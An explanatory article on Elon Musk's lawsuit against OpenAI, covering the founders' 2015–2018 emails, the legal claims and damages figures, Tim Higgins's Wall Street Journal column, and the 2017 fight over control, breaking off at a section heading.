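# Tim Higgins on OpenAI's founding disputes revealed by the Musk litigation

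## What is the Musk–OpenAI lawsuit, and how did the founders' emails become public?

Tim Higgins is a business columnist at The Wall Street Journal who has written about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity he had helped found and fund into a business. OpenAI replied that Musk had favored a for-profit structure in 2017 and had left when his co-founders would not let him control it. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, after deliberating for two hours, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). By then the two sides had made public much of the founders' private correspondence from 2015 to 2018.

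### The founders, and why the legal form mattered

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. They wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The phrase appears in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 15, 2026 ruling on FindLaw in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the facts neither side disputed.

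Musk, who already ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, became co-chairs. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and took the same job at OpenAI, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, wrote many of the progress reports Musk received. Shivon Zilis worked for Musk and carried messages between him and the others. The judge described Zilis as an OpenAI board member when discussing events of 2017, but OpenAI says she was Musk's liaison then and joined the board only after he left it in February 2018.

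The founders set OpenAI up as a nonprofit. A nonprofit can own property, pay salaries and charge for its work, but it has no shareholders and must use its assets for its stated purpose. It therefore depends heavily on donors, who get nothing back beyond a possible tax deduction. A for-profit company can sell shares, or other rights to future profits, to people who would not donate the same sum. Brockman saw this difference while raising money. He told Musk in a January 2018 email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, that the people he had approached had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments".

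The quarrel arose from the sums involved. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, by the judge's count, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent, which he kept paying until September 2020. (Other totals run as high as about $44 million, but both sides used $38 million at trial.) He received no ownership stake in return. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, whose investors could earn capped returns. Four months later Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in exchange for rights to as much as $20 billion of the profits. In its first public reply to Musk, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its founders had come to expect costs of "billions of dollars per year", far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise.

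The for-profit arm has since become a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but also a public purpose named in its charter. The founders sometimes called this kind of company a "b-corp" in their messages. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and holds a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026.

### From the state suit to the Oakland trial

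Musk first sued in late February 2024 in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. He wanted an order that would stop OpenAI from benefiting financially from its AI and make it share more of its research, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Musk wanted control over OpenAI, emails released by the company allege*. He then voluntarily withdrew the suit and filed a new one in federal court on August 5, 2024. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* describes both steps but misdates the state suit to 2023.

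The federal case grew quickly. By November 2024 Musk had 26 claims and was asking the court to halt OpenAI's further conversion into a for-profit business. Microsoft was a defendant, and xAI, the AI company Musk had started in 2023, had joined him as a plaintiff. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers went ahead with the claims about the founding promises and put off those about competition, such as antitrust and false advertising, along with OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk.

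In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked her to end four of these by summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge can give when no important fact is in dispute. The four were:

- breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI diverted money that Musk had given for a specific charitable purpose
- unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants kept a benefit, at Musk's expense, that they had no right to keep
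- fraud, meaning that they knowingly made false statements and Musk reasonably relied on them
- constructive fraud, a related claim about concealment by someone who owes another person a special duty of trust

OpenAI first argued that a donor had no right to bring the charitable trust claim, since California had long left the policing of charities to its attorney general. It also argued that Musk had not paid OpenAI directly. Much of his money went through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard. The firms legally own the money once a donor pays it in, and pass it on at the donor's suggestion. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. She held that a donor who gives for a particular purpose has a special interest in seeing it respected, even if the money goes through an intermediary. Musk testified that he had attached two conditions to his gifts, that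 OpenAI would be open source and that it would stay a nonprofit. She left it to the trial to decide whether he had.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers's ruling of January 15, 2026 let all four claims go forward. She also let Musk pursue Microsoft on the theory that it had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties, but dismissed two other claims against the company. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff overstated the ruling, saying in a statement printed in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* that it confirmed "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given "knowingly false assurances". Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive. A judge deciding such a motion must read the evidence in the light most favorable to the side opposing it, here Musk.

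That question dropped out of the case, at least formally, three days before jury selection, when the judge agreed to Musk's request to drop the fraud claims. Two of the original 26 claims remained, charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). This changed what Musk had to prove with the old emails. Fraud requires a knowing falsehood, but a charitable trust claim can succeed without one, provided that the donor gave on certain terms and the recipients later broke them.

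The trial was to have two parts. In the first, a nine-person jury would hear the evidence and give an advisory verdict, which the judge could reject. In the second, she alone would decide on remedies.

### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted the court to undo the for-profit conversion and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. He also wanted money, though press reports gave at least three different totals for the amount.

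The $134 billion figure comes from C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist and Musk's expert witness. For a January 2026 filing, he estimated that the defendants had made $79 billion to $134 billion in "wrongful gains" from Musk's early help, which included his contacts and reputation as well as his cash. Claims Journal's *Musk Seeks up to $134 Billion From OpenAI And Microsoft* (2026) gives the ranges as $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion for OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion for Microsoft. The estimate measures the defendants' gains rather than Musk's losses, and its upper end is about 3,500 times his donations. OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to keep the analysis from the jury, calling it "made up" and "unverifiable".

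In January, Musk's lawyers argued that he was entitled to the gains. In April, they asked that the money go to OpenAI's own charity instead. The Decoder's *Musk updates OpenAI lawsuit to redirect potential $150B in damages*, citing the Journal, then put the amount at potentially more than $150 billion. OpenAI complained of a "legal ambush", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026).

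Reporters differed on what the new number covered. Courthouse News called it compensatory and punitive damages. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) described it as money for the defendants to "disgorge", or hand over, to the nonprofit. The second description fits Musk's filings better, since Wazzan counted only gains. The new number may be an update of the January estimate, but Mekelburg and Burnson were still using $134 billion in late April, after the recipient had changed.

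Parameter, a minor news site, reported a higher demand of "up to $180 billion" without tying it to any calculation. A rise in OpenAI's value does not obviously explain the figure. Wazzan had used a valuation of $500 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft*, and by the trial the company was worth $852 billion. Increasing the top of his range in proportion would have given about $229 billion. Of the three figures, $134 billion is the most reliable.

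### Who released the documents, and why

In the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side must give the other its relevant documents, which can include private emails. Outsiders generally see these documents only when a lawyer attaches them to a public filing or shows them in court. OpenAI did not need to wait for any of this before publishing emails that its own leaders had sent and received.

OpenAI first published some of the emails on March 5, 2024, about a week after Musk sued in state court. In a blog post, Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and two colleagues quoted a handful of Musk's emails and said they would seek to have the case dismissed. They chose messages to show that Musk had accepted the need for far more money than a nonprofit could raise, and that he had wanted control. They also blacked out parts of the messages, and some readers tried to recover the missing words with AI tools.

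Musk's lawyers responded in court in November 2024, publicly filing founders' emails with the enlarged complaint and the request to stop the conversion. They filed the emails to show that OpenAI had taken Musk's donations on the promise that it would be a charity. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* used emails from the case to describe a 2017 power struggle over who would be chief executive.

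OpenAI published its second post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, on December 13, 2024, the day its written opposition to Musk's request was due. It almost certainly chose the documents to support the claim in the title. The post was much fuller than the first, with a timeline, long email threads, text messages between Brockman and Zilis, and the registration of a company that Musk had told his wealth manager to create in September 2017. One thread could help either side. On September 20, 2017, Musk told the others to go off on their own "or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", which helps his case, but he was answering an email in which Sutskever and Brockman objected to how much power he would have, which helps OpenAI's. In the January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers quoted Musk's reply but not the email he was answering.

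The most personal material surfaced in January 2026. A private journal that Brockman kept on his computer had turned up in discovery, and Musk's lawyers quoted from it to avoid summary judgment. The day after the ruling, OpenAI responded with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which placed the quoted fragments within longer extracts from the journal and from notes of a call.

In at least one place the longer text changes the meaning. Musk's lawyers had written that Musk insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the call notes, Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to something that is essentially philanthropic "and is B-corp or C-corp" (a C-corp is an ordinary American company). The judge had also written that Musk insisted on a "philanthropic endeavor" and left out the rest of the sentence. OpenAI's post also omits two lines that the judge had quoted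 the day before: Brockman's "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and "it would be nice to be making the billions".

The trial made more of the record public, including founding emails from 2015, and neither side could simply leave out the awkward lines. Gonzalez Rogers had allowed the parties to keep some papers sealed in January, but had warned that she would reconsider this for any they used as trial exhibits. The people who had written the messages also had to explain them under oath to opposing lawyers. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman about the $1 billion line after Brockman had valued his stake in OpenAI at almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed Musk on how much he had really given. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," Musk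 said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

This makes the exhibits better evidence than the blog posts or the lawyers' excerpts, but not neutral. Lawyers chose which documents to show, and the witnesses were describing events almost nine years old with a lot of money at stake. A reader who sees one of these quotations in a newspaper column would benefit from checking who first released it and when.

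## What does Tim Higgins say about the dispute?

Before he wrote about the OpenAI case, Higgins reported on carmakers from Detroit for almost a decade, according to his publisher, Penguin Random House. He also covered cars and technology for the Journal, and later became a columnist. He has interviewed Musk several times, according to Penguin's *Tim Higgins*. He often appears on CNBC and co-hosts "Bold Names", the Journal's weekly podcast of interviews with business leaders, according to AbeBooks' *Tim Higgins*.

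Higgins's book *Power Play* (2021) is a history of Tesla. It begins in 2003 with two friends, Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning, who wanted to build fuel-efficient sports cars. Musk joined as an early investor and later became chief executive, as Kirkus Reviews' *Power Play* recounts. Penguin advertised the book by asking whether Musk was "an underdog, an antihero, a conman", or some mixture. Higgins seems to have left the matter open. Schleier wrote in an admiring review, *'Power Play'*, that the only question Higgins did not answer was whether Musk's ends had justified his means. Another reviewer, quoted on Book Marks, concluded from the book that Tesla could not have succeeded without Musk, although Penguin's summary says his antics repeatedly brought the company close to collapse.

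Musk publicly attacked the book and, according to Higgins, called it "nonsense". Shepherd Express found its portrait of Musk plausible but noted that much of it came from anonymous Tesla executives, so readers could not check it. Having written the book, Higgins knew Musk's career unusually well by the time of the trial.

### The column of May 2026

Higgins wrote about the case in early May 2026, a few days after opening arguments, in his Journal column *The lore of Sam Altman is being tested like never before* (Higgins, 2026). Musk had testified by then but Altman had not, and the verdict was about two weeks away.

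The column is mostly about Altman's fitness to run OpenAI as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Higgins uses "lore" to mean the story people in Silicon Valley tell about a founder, which helps the founder raise money and keep his job. Altman's lore was that he always won. The investor Paul Graham once said that if you dropped Altman on an island of cannibals, he would be king in five years. Higgins writes, "Now, the cannibals are at the gate."

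Higgins lists several troubles that Altman and OpenAI faced besides the trial. Someone had recently attacked Altman's home in San Francisco. OpenAI's rival Anthropic was gaining customers and racing it to go public. Berber Jin, another Journal reporter, had found that OpenAI was missing its own revenue targets, which Higgins considers especially worrying for a company that investors had just valued at $852 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, responded to Bloomberg News that the company felt it was beating its plan. On the day of opening arguments, Altman was due at an Amazon event in San Francisco. He sent a video instead, saying his schedule "got taken away from me".

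Higgins thinks Altman could either become "the Musk of his era", a founder who survives terrible trouble and proves the doubters wrong, or end up like Travis Kalanick, the Uber co-founder who lost his job amid scandals before the company went public. Musk faced a similar moment in 2008, when Tesla was struggling and some directors doubted he should be chief executive. Higgins imagines a different leader might have turned Tesla into a battery-pack supplier. Musk kept going, Tesla became the world's most valuable car company, and "his lore was born".

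Higgins treats the lawsuit as an ordinary hazard of founding a startup. He writes that a startup's first years tend to turn partners into enemies, and mentions that Musk does not speak well of one of Tesla's co-founders either. An older exchange between Musk and Altman, used as evidence in the case, fits this description. Altman told Musk that OpenAI probably would not have happened without him and that his public attacks hurt. According to Fortune (2026), Musk apologized for being hurtful but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake".

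Higgins covers OpenAI's history in two sentences, saying that Musk and Altman created it as a nonprofit, then fell out, and that Altman then created a for-profit subsidiary. He also gives the company's defense, which is that Musk knew OpenAI needed a for-profit arm to raise money and recruit people, and that Musk sued because he was now a competitor. Higgins adds that Musk's AI company, xAI, is a for-profit business and had become part of SpaceX, which was also preparing to go public.

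This is a fair but very thin summary of the two sides' positions. Brockman appears only in the photo caption, as OpenAI's president, and Sutskever does not appear at all. Higgins does not mention the founders' 2017 contest over control or Musk's proposal to merge OpenAI into Tesla, both of which OpenAI had included in its public timeline in December 2024. So readers learn that there was "a falling-out" but not what it was about. It is surprising that a historian of Tesla left out the Tesla proposal, even in a short column.

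Higgins also writes that Musk was seeking damages that "could exceed $180 billion", without saying who would get the money. His colleague Angel Au-Yeung gave the same figure in a news report and explained that OpenAI's for-profit business would pay it to the nonprofit. Because Higgins mentions the sum while discussing what Musk personally had at stake, a reader could easily think Musk would keep it.

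The column includes a disclosure that News Corp, the Journal's owner, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI. The same line appears in Au-Yeung's report, so it looks like the paper's standard notice. The deal gives Higgins's employer a commercial interest in OpenAI, but the column does not seem to favor the company, since it dwells on its missed targets and its leader's reputation. Higgins does not mention that he wrote a book about Musk or that Musk denounced it.

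### Had Musk "already won"?

Higgins's boldest claim is that Musk had "already won in a lot of ways", whatever the jury decided. He concedes that some legal scholars, whom he doesn't name, thought Musk would probably lose. Fortune had called the suit a long shot the week before, in an article that drew on Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago. Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave Musk a 58% chance of winning when the trial opened, but his chances fell to nearly 20% after closing arguments, according to Semafor.

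The victory Higgins describes is the damage to Altman's reputation. Musk had been calling his former partner "Scam Altman" for two years, and Higgins thinks the lasting danger for OpenAI is the worry that Altman cannot be trusted. Higgins also describes Musk as thin-skinned on the witness stand and repeats a prospective juror's description of him as a "world-class jerk". But he thinks this harms Musk less, because people who dislike Musk can still admire his cars and rockets, while Altman's record of changing the world is "less obvious".

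Higgins offers little evidence that the label had stuck. His one example from outside the courthouse is a man he overheard in a bar near Altman's home. The man had been talking about AI and job security, and he told the bartender that Altman was "actually Satan". The remark supports another of Higgins's points, that Altman has become the face of AI for people who fear it, but it has nothing to do with whether Altman betrayed a charity or misled Musk. Distrust of Altman also predates the lawsuit. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, about three months before Musk first sued, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board took him back within days. Investors also agreed to the $852 billion valuation after two years of hearing Musk's complaints.

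Musk kept using the label. In July 2026, two months after he lost, he wrote "Scam Altman strikes again" when Apple sued OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk And Sam Altman Spar On X*, which quotes CNBC. By then Altman was insulting him back. *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the two men trading insults while their companies competed to lead in AI. Higgins was right that a verdict would not end the name-calling, but it is less clear that Musk was winning it.

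### What the comparison with Tesla and Uber leaves out

The comparison with other founders helps explain why a quarrel over events of 2015 to 2018 could matter so much in 2026, when OpenAI was about to ask the public for money and investors wanted to know whether its leader would last. It also gives a believable reason for the bitterness, since people who build something together often disagree later about who deserves the credit.

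Oddly, Higgins does not mention Altman's firing in November 2023, which is the closest match to his own Tesla example. If the test of a founder is whether he survives a doubting board, Altman passed it then, and more dramatically than Musk did in 2008.

The larger difficulty is that Tesla and Uber were ordinary companies. If Tesla's directors had decided in 2008 to sell battery packs, Musk might have been furious, but the company had no charitable purpose to betray, and its shareholders could reasonably judge the decision by whether it made money. OpenAI did have a charitable purpose, and Musk's complaint was that its leaders had abandoned it. OpenAI's later success doesn't answer that complaint and, if anything, raises the stakes of the dispute.

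The same goes for Kalanick, whose investors at Uber wanted a chief executive who could take the company public and made their money without him. At OpenAI the nonprofit controls the business, so the people deciding whether Altman stays are supposed to consider the mission as well as the share price. Higgins asks an investor's question, whether Altman is the right person to take OpenAI "to the next level", while a donor or a regulator might ask whether he has kept the organization to its purpose.

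Higgins's remark about startups and early partners has a similar limit. It may explain why Musk sued, but Musk could have sued out of jealousy and still been right about the charity. The journalist Mathew Ingram made roughly this argument, with visible reluctance, in *When the worst person you know makes a good point*. He argued that Musk can be a difficult or terrible person and still have a good point about OpenAI's original goal.

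### How other journalists saw the trial

Max Chafkin of Bloomberg Businessweek thought that both sides were losing. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026), published at the end of the trial's second week, he wrote that Musk and OpenAI seemed to be surrendering the "moral high ground" that had once set the company apart. Higgins compares OpenAI with Tesla and Uber, whose founders never promised to run a charity. Chafkin's standard is probably better, because he judges OpenAI by what its founders said it would be.

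Others, such as Judd Legum (2026) in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, doubted that Musk was winning anything. Higgins saw some of the same weaknesses in Musk's testimony but gave them less weight because he believed Musk's reputation could withstand them.

Reputation did matter during the trial. Three days after Chafkin's piece, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun" document had appeared. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had said the case came down to whom the jurors would believe. So Higgins had good reason to write about character, although the jury eventually found that Musk had sued too late.

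Semafor, writing after closing arguments, also concluded that "everybody lost", because the emails, texts and diary entries had shown the industry's leaders at their worst. Unlike Higgins, it also discussed the charity. Semafor argued that the nonprofit had vastly more resources than when Musk left, and only because OpenAI had created a for-profit company. That is a serious point in OpenAI's favor, though a charity can grow rich and still drift from its purpose. Semafor also wrote that Musk wanted both the company and the charity to "go down in flames", which is hard to reconcile with his request in April that any money go to the charity.

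Some writers thought the feud was the wrong subject. Mother Jones' *The Girls Are Fighting, AI Edition* (2026) complained that while Musk and Altman squabbled over corporate structure, OpenAI had openly given up responsibility for ensuring safety. After the verdict, The New Republic's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Are on the Same Side* argued that the leaders of the AI industry all had the same goal, whatever they said about each other in court or online.

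## Who sought control of OpenAI, and why did Musk leave in 2018?

Musk had doubts about OpenAI's nonprofit form before it had a name. On November 20, 2015, Altman sent him a plan for "YC AI", a Delaware nonprofit tied to Y Combinator. Its researchers would get a salary from the nonprofit and stock from Y Combinator. Musk replied that this muddied their incentives and that a better choice was probably "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". OpenAI put this email at the top of its December 2024 timeline. But less than three weeks after sending it, Musk drafted an opening for the launch announcement that called OpenAI a nonprofit.

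### The cost of computing

The question of structure came back in 2017 because of the cost of computers. Sutskever explained the problem to Musk in an update that June. Extra machines had once let a lab run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers could now link hundreds of chips for a single experiment, and Sutskever thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10- to 100-fold.

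In July he asked for an increase from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips used for training AI. He estimated they would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to rise exponentially, though he believed AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware. Donors could plausibly have covered the first year, but not the whole amount.

Musk met Brockman and Sutskever on July 13 to discuss merging with Cerebras, a chip startup, and the conversation turned to OpenAI's legal form. Brockman texted Zilis afterwards that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit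 business in research and hardware in 2018, and eventually turn into a government project. On August 11 OpenAI's software beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time "to make the next step for OpenAI" and called the win "the triggering event".

So by August all of them wanted some kind of for-profit company, and Musk was among the most eager. But they had not settled who would own and run it.

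### What Musk asked for

Altman told the jury that Musk first sought 90% of the equity, according to DW. "It then softened, but it always was a majority," Altman said. In a September 4 text message, which OpenAI attributes to Zilis, the range was 50% to 60% and Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Musk was the largest donor and thought his stake should reflect that. OpenAI says he also told the others that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

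Altman testified that this split undervalued the work of Brockman and Sutskever. Brockman's instinct was to divide the shares equally, but Zilis told Musk in late August that Brockman and Sutskever would probably settle for stakes slightly above a tenth of his. They also wanted an "ironclad" agreement that he would give up control after two or three years. Musk replied within minutes that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

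Musk also wanted to be chief executive. Brockman recalled a meeting at which Musk at first seemed open to Altman having the job but in the end "said people needed to know he was in charge" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Musk set out his terms for the board in an email to Sutskever early on September 13. As the main investor, he would appoint four directors. The holders of common stock would elect three, initially Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 people, or to 16 if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world", while his own seats would stay at four.

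| Directors on the board | Musk's appointees | Musk's share of votes | Could they pass a motion alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | Yes |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | No, but they could block one |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | No |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | No |

On these numbers, Musk would have lost his majority as soon as an eighth director joined. But under the same email, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, that required six votes, including at least three from Musk's own appointees. Any two of his appointees could therefore have blocked new directors and preserved his majority indefinitely. The other founders could also have blocked new directors, but that would only have kept them in the minority.

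Musk may well have meant what he wrote. He called 25% his minimum "comfort level" and added that if everyone else on a large board opposed the founders, "we should probably lose". At trial he said that investors would have quickly diluted his majority stake, according to Bloomberg Law. But a company's board normally decides when to issue new shares, and he would have controlled the board. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect, so Musk's terms left him free to change his mind.

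The founders also asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died. According to Altman, he said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children".

On September 15, two days after the board email, Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The talks must have seemed close to success. OpenAI says Musk even asked his co-founders to check his references with people who had worked closely with him. One of them warned that he tended to vilify people who quit his companies.

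Musk had also offered Brockman and Sutskever free Teslas. Brockman accepted one but told the jury he thought Musk was trying to influence him, Wang reports. He also described a meeting about equity at which Musk stormed around the table, so angry that Brockman expected to be hit. *Musk's AI empire is unraveling* (2026), from Electrek, a site very critical of Musk, says that Musk said "I decline", tore a painting off the wall and threatened to withhold funding. As a defendant with a fortune at stake, Brockman had a strong motive to make Musk look bad, but the emails show a similar temper.

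### The exchange of September 20

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. But on September 20, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a long email on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that just before making a final commitment, they realized they had been careless about what control would mean if OpenAI succeeded.

Sutskever and Brockman's main objection was that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but they had seen during the negotiation how much control mattered to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive while saying that he hated the job. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared this fear, and so thought it was a bad idea to build a company "where you could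 become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had told them that their best protection was that they could leave. They disagreed, because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than anyone who worked there.

This objection is strong because it doesn't depend on Musk having bad intentions. The voting rules in his own email support it.

They suspected Altman of wanting power as well. They did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and his reasons kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?" But they also credited him with standing his ground on control when they had not. They blamed themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years distract them, offered to give up equity and make themselves "easily firable", and asked all four to meet that day.

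Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could either leave and do something on their own or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. He added that he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer.

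At trial Musk said that his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and really wanted as many shares as they could get. The first claim is fair, since they did change their minds very late, and they admitted they had been thinking about money. But they also offered to give up their equity, which people trying to get more shares would be unlikely to do.

Musk kept asking for more control after the for-profit plan failed. In early October, according to OpenAI, Zilis said Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to recruit its staff if they left. Zilis conceded on cross-examination that neither man ever agreed to stay for the two years Musk wanted, Local News Matters reports.

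### A billion dollars announced, $38 million paid

Musk's bargaining power came from his money. In 2015 Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought the figure would make them sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook and told them to announce $1 billion. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote. The announcement said the donors together had "committed $1 billion", a phrase OpenAI (2025) quotes in its request for summary judgment. The pledge was joint, with Musk as guarantor, although Electrek and others describe it as his alone.

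OpenAI received about $133 million in donations from 2016 to 2020. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI said more than $90 million of that came from donors other than Musk. Taken literally, Musk's promise would have cost him around $900 million, although he set no deadline.

The $38 million used at trial is the lowest of several counts of what Musk actually gave. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) gives "over $44 million", OpenAI's March 2024 post gives "less than $45M", and Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer said about $45 million. Musk wrote on X in 2023 that he had given $100 million, which looks like an exaggeration. The trial figure is probably the most careful, because it came after both sides had gone through the payments in discovery. It is about 29% of all donations over the five years. Musk's share was much larger early on, and in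 November 2017 he complained to Brockman that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash.

Musk seems to have stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million after about five payments. Excluding the $12.7 million he paid in rent, his contributions came to about $25 million. The judge's ruling on FindLaw says the quarterly payments ran "from 2016 to 2017", but eight of them would have totaled $40 million, more than he gave altogether. An earlier stop fits the opening statement of OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, who said that Musk had cut off the donations in the middle of the talks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reid Hoffman, an investor and another early donor, covered salaries and running costs. Musk kept paying the rent, including just under $10 million after he had left the board.

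Savitt said Musk had used his funding to bully the others, while Musk said he had begun to lose trust in the team. Musk's email of September 20 gives some support to both accounts, because he was plainly worried about paying for people who might leave, and he made his money conditional on their staying. A donor is entitled to stop giving, but Musk was also negotiating for a majority of the company they would work for, so cutting off their salaries put pressure on them whether or not he meant it to.

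### The Tesla proposal

A few weeks after the talks collapsed, Musk told the others it was lucky that they had not formed the for-profit, because it could never have raised enough money. OpenAI says he then began trying to persuade them to merge OpenAI with Tesla.

Zilis described several versions of the idea at trial. In one, Altman would have joined Tesla's board. She said this offer "was on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). In another, the founders would have moved to Tesla to lead a new AI lab. Financial Times' *Elon Musk tried to recruit Sam Altman for role at Tesla* dates that offer to 2018. Techzine, citing the Journal, reports that Musk also proposed making OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused.

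Sutskever and Brockman had already given a good reason in their September email, when they objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla. Tesla had a duty to maximize returns for its shareholders, and OpenAI's mission was different. This is awkward for Musk's later lawsuit, because a subsidiary of a listed carmaker would have been at least as far from a charity as the for-profit arm he sued over.

In January 2018 the founders also considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of new digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says that Musk first agreed and told them they had solved the funding problem. But on January 31 he wrote that he would not support the offering because OpenAI would lose its credibility.

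In the same email, Musk warned that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI's timeline summarizes this as certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla", but he did not write that. He saw two options and thought they might do both: a major expansion of OpenAI, with much larger donations and a stronger board, and a major expansion of Tesla's own AI work. If nothing changed, he would reduce his involvement to "near zero".

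He narrowed this to Tesla within a day, after hearing from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who then worked for him there. Karpathy wrote that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", the best-known phrase in the correspondence. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman early on February 1, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". The judge's ruling attributes Karpathy's phrase to Musk.

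Karpathy argued that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not match Google's spending. He said that building its own product would take years and distract from research, and that investors might push OpenAI in the wrong direction. Tesla already had cars, onboard computers and a supply chain. He thought that with OpenAI's help, Tesla could have full self-driving working in about two or three years, sell far more cars and use the revenue to pay for AI research. His argument about costs was sound, but his self-driving estimate was badly wrong. In April 2026 Musk was still postponing unsupervised driving to "probably Q4", according to Electrek.

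Karpathy's move to Tesla had already caused bad feeling. OpenAI says that in early 2017 Musk asked for a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Karpathy, Sutskever, Brockman and a colleague, Scott Gray, spent significant time on it, and Musk then recruited Karpathy while still on OpenAI's board. Electrek dates the hire to late 2017, but OpenAI places it before the talks on structure. Musk testified that Karpathy was already planning to leave. Brockman said Musk had come to him with "an apology and a confession".

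Both could be true, since someone thinking of leaving can still be recruited. But Musk had written to a Tesla vice president that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me" and that "it had to be done". It sounds as if he knew he was taking someone his partners wanted to keep. Bloomberg Law also reports an email in which he told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with approaches to OpenAI's staff, and he told the jury, "I believe it's a free world."

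### Why he left

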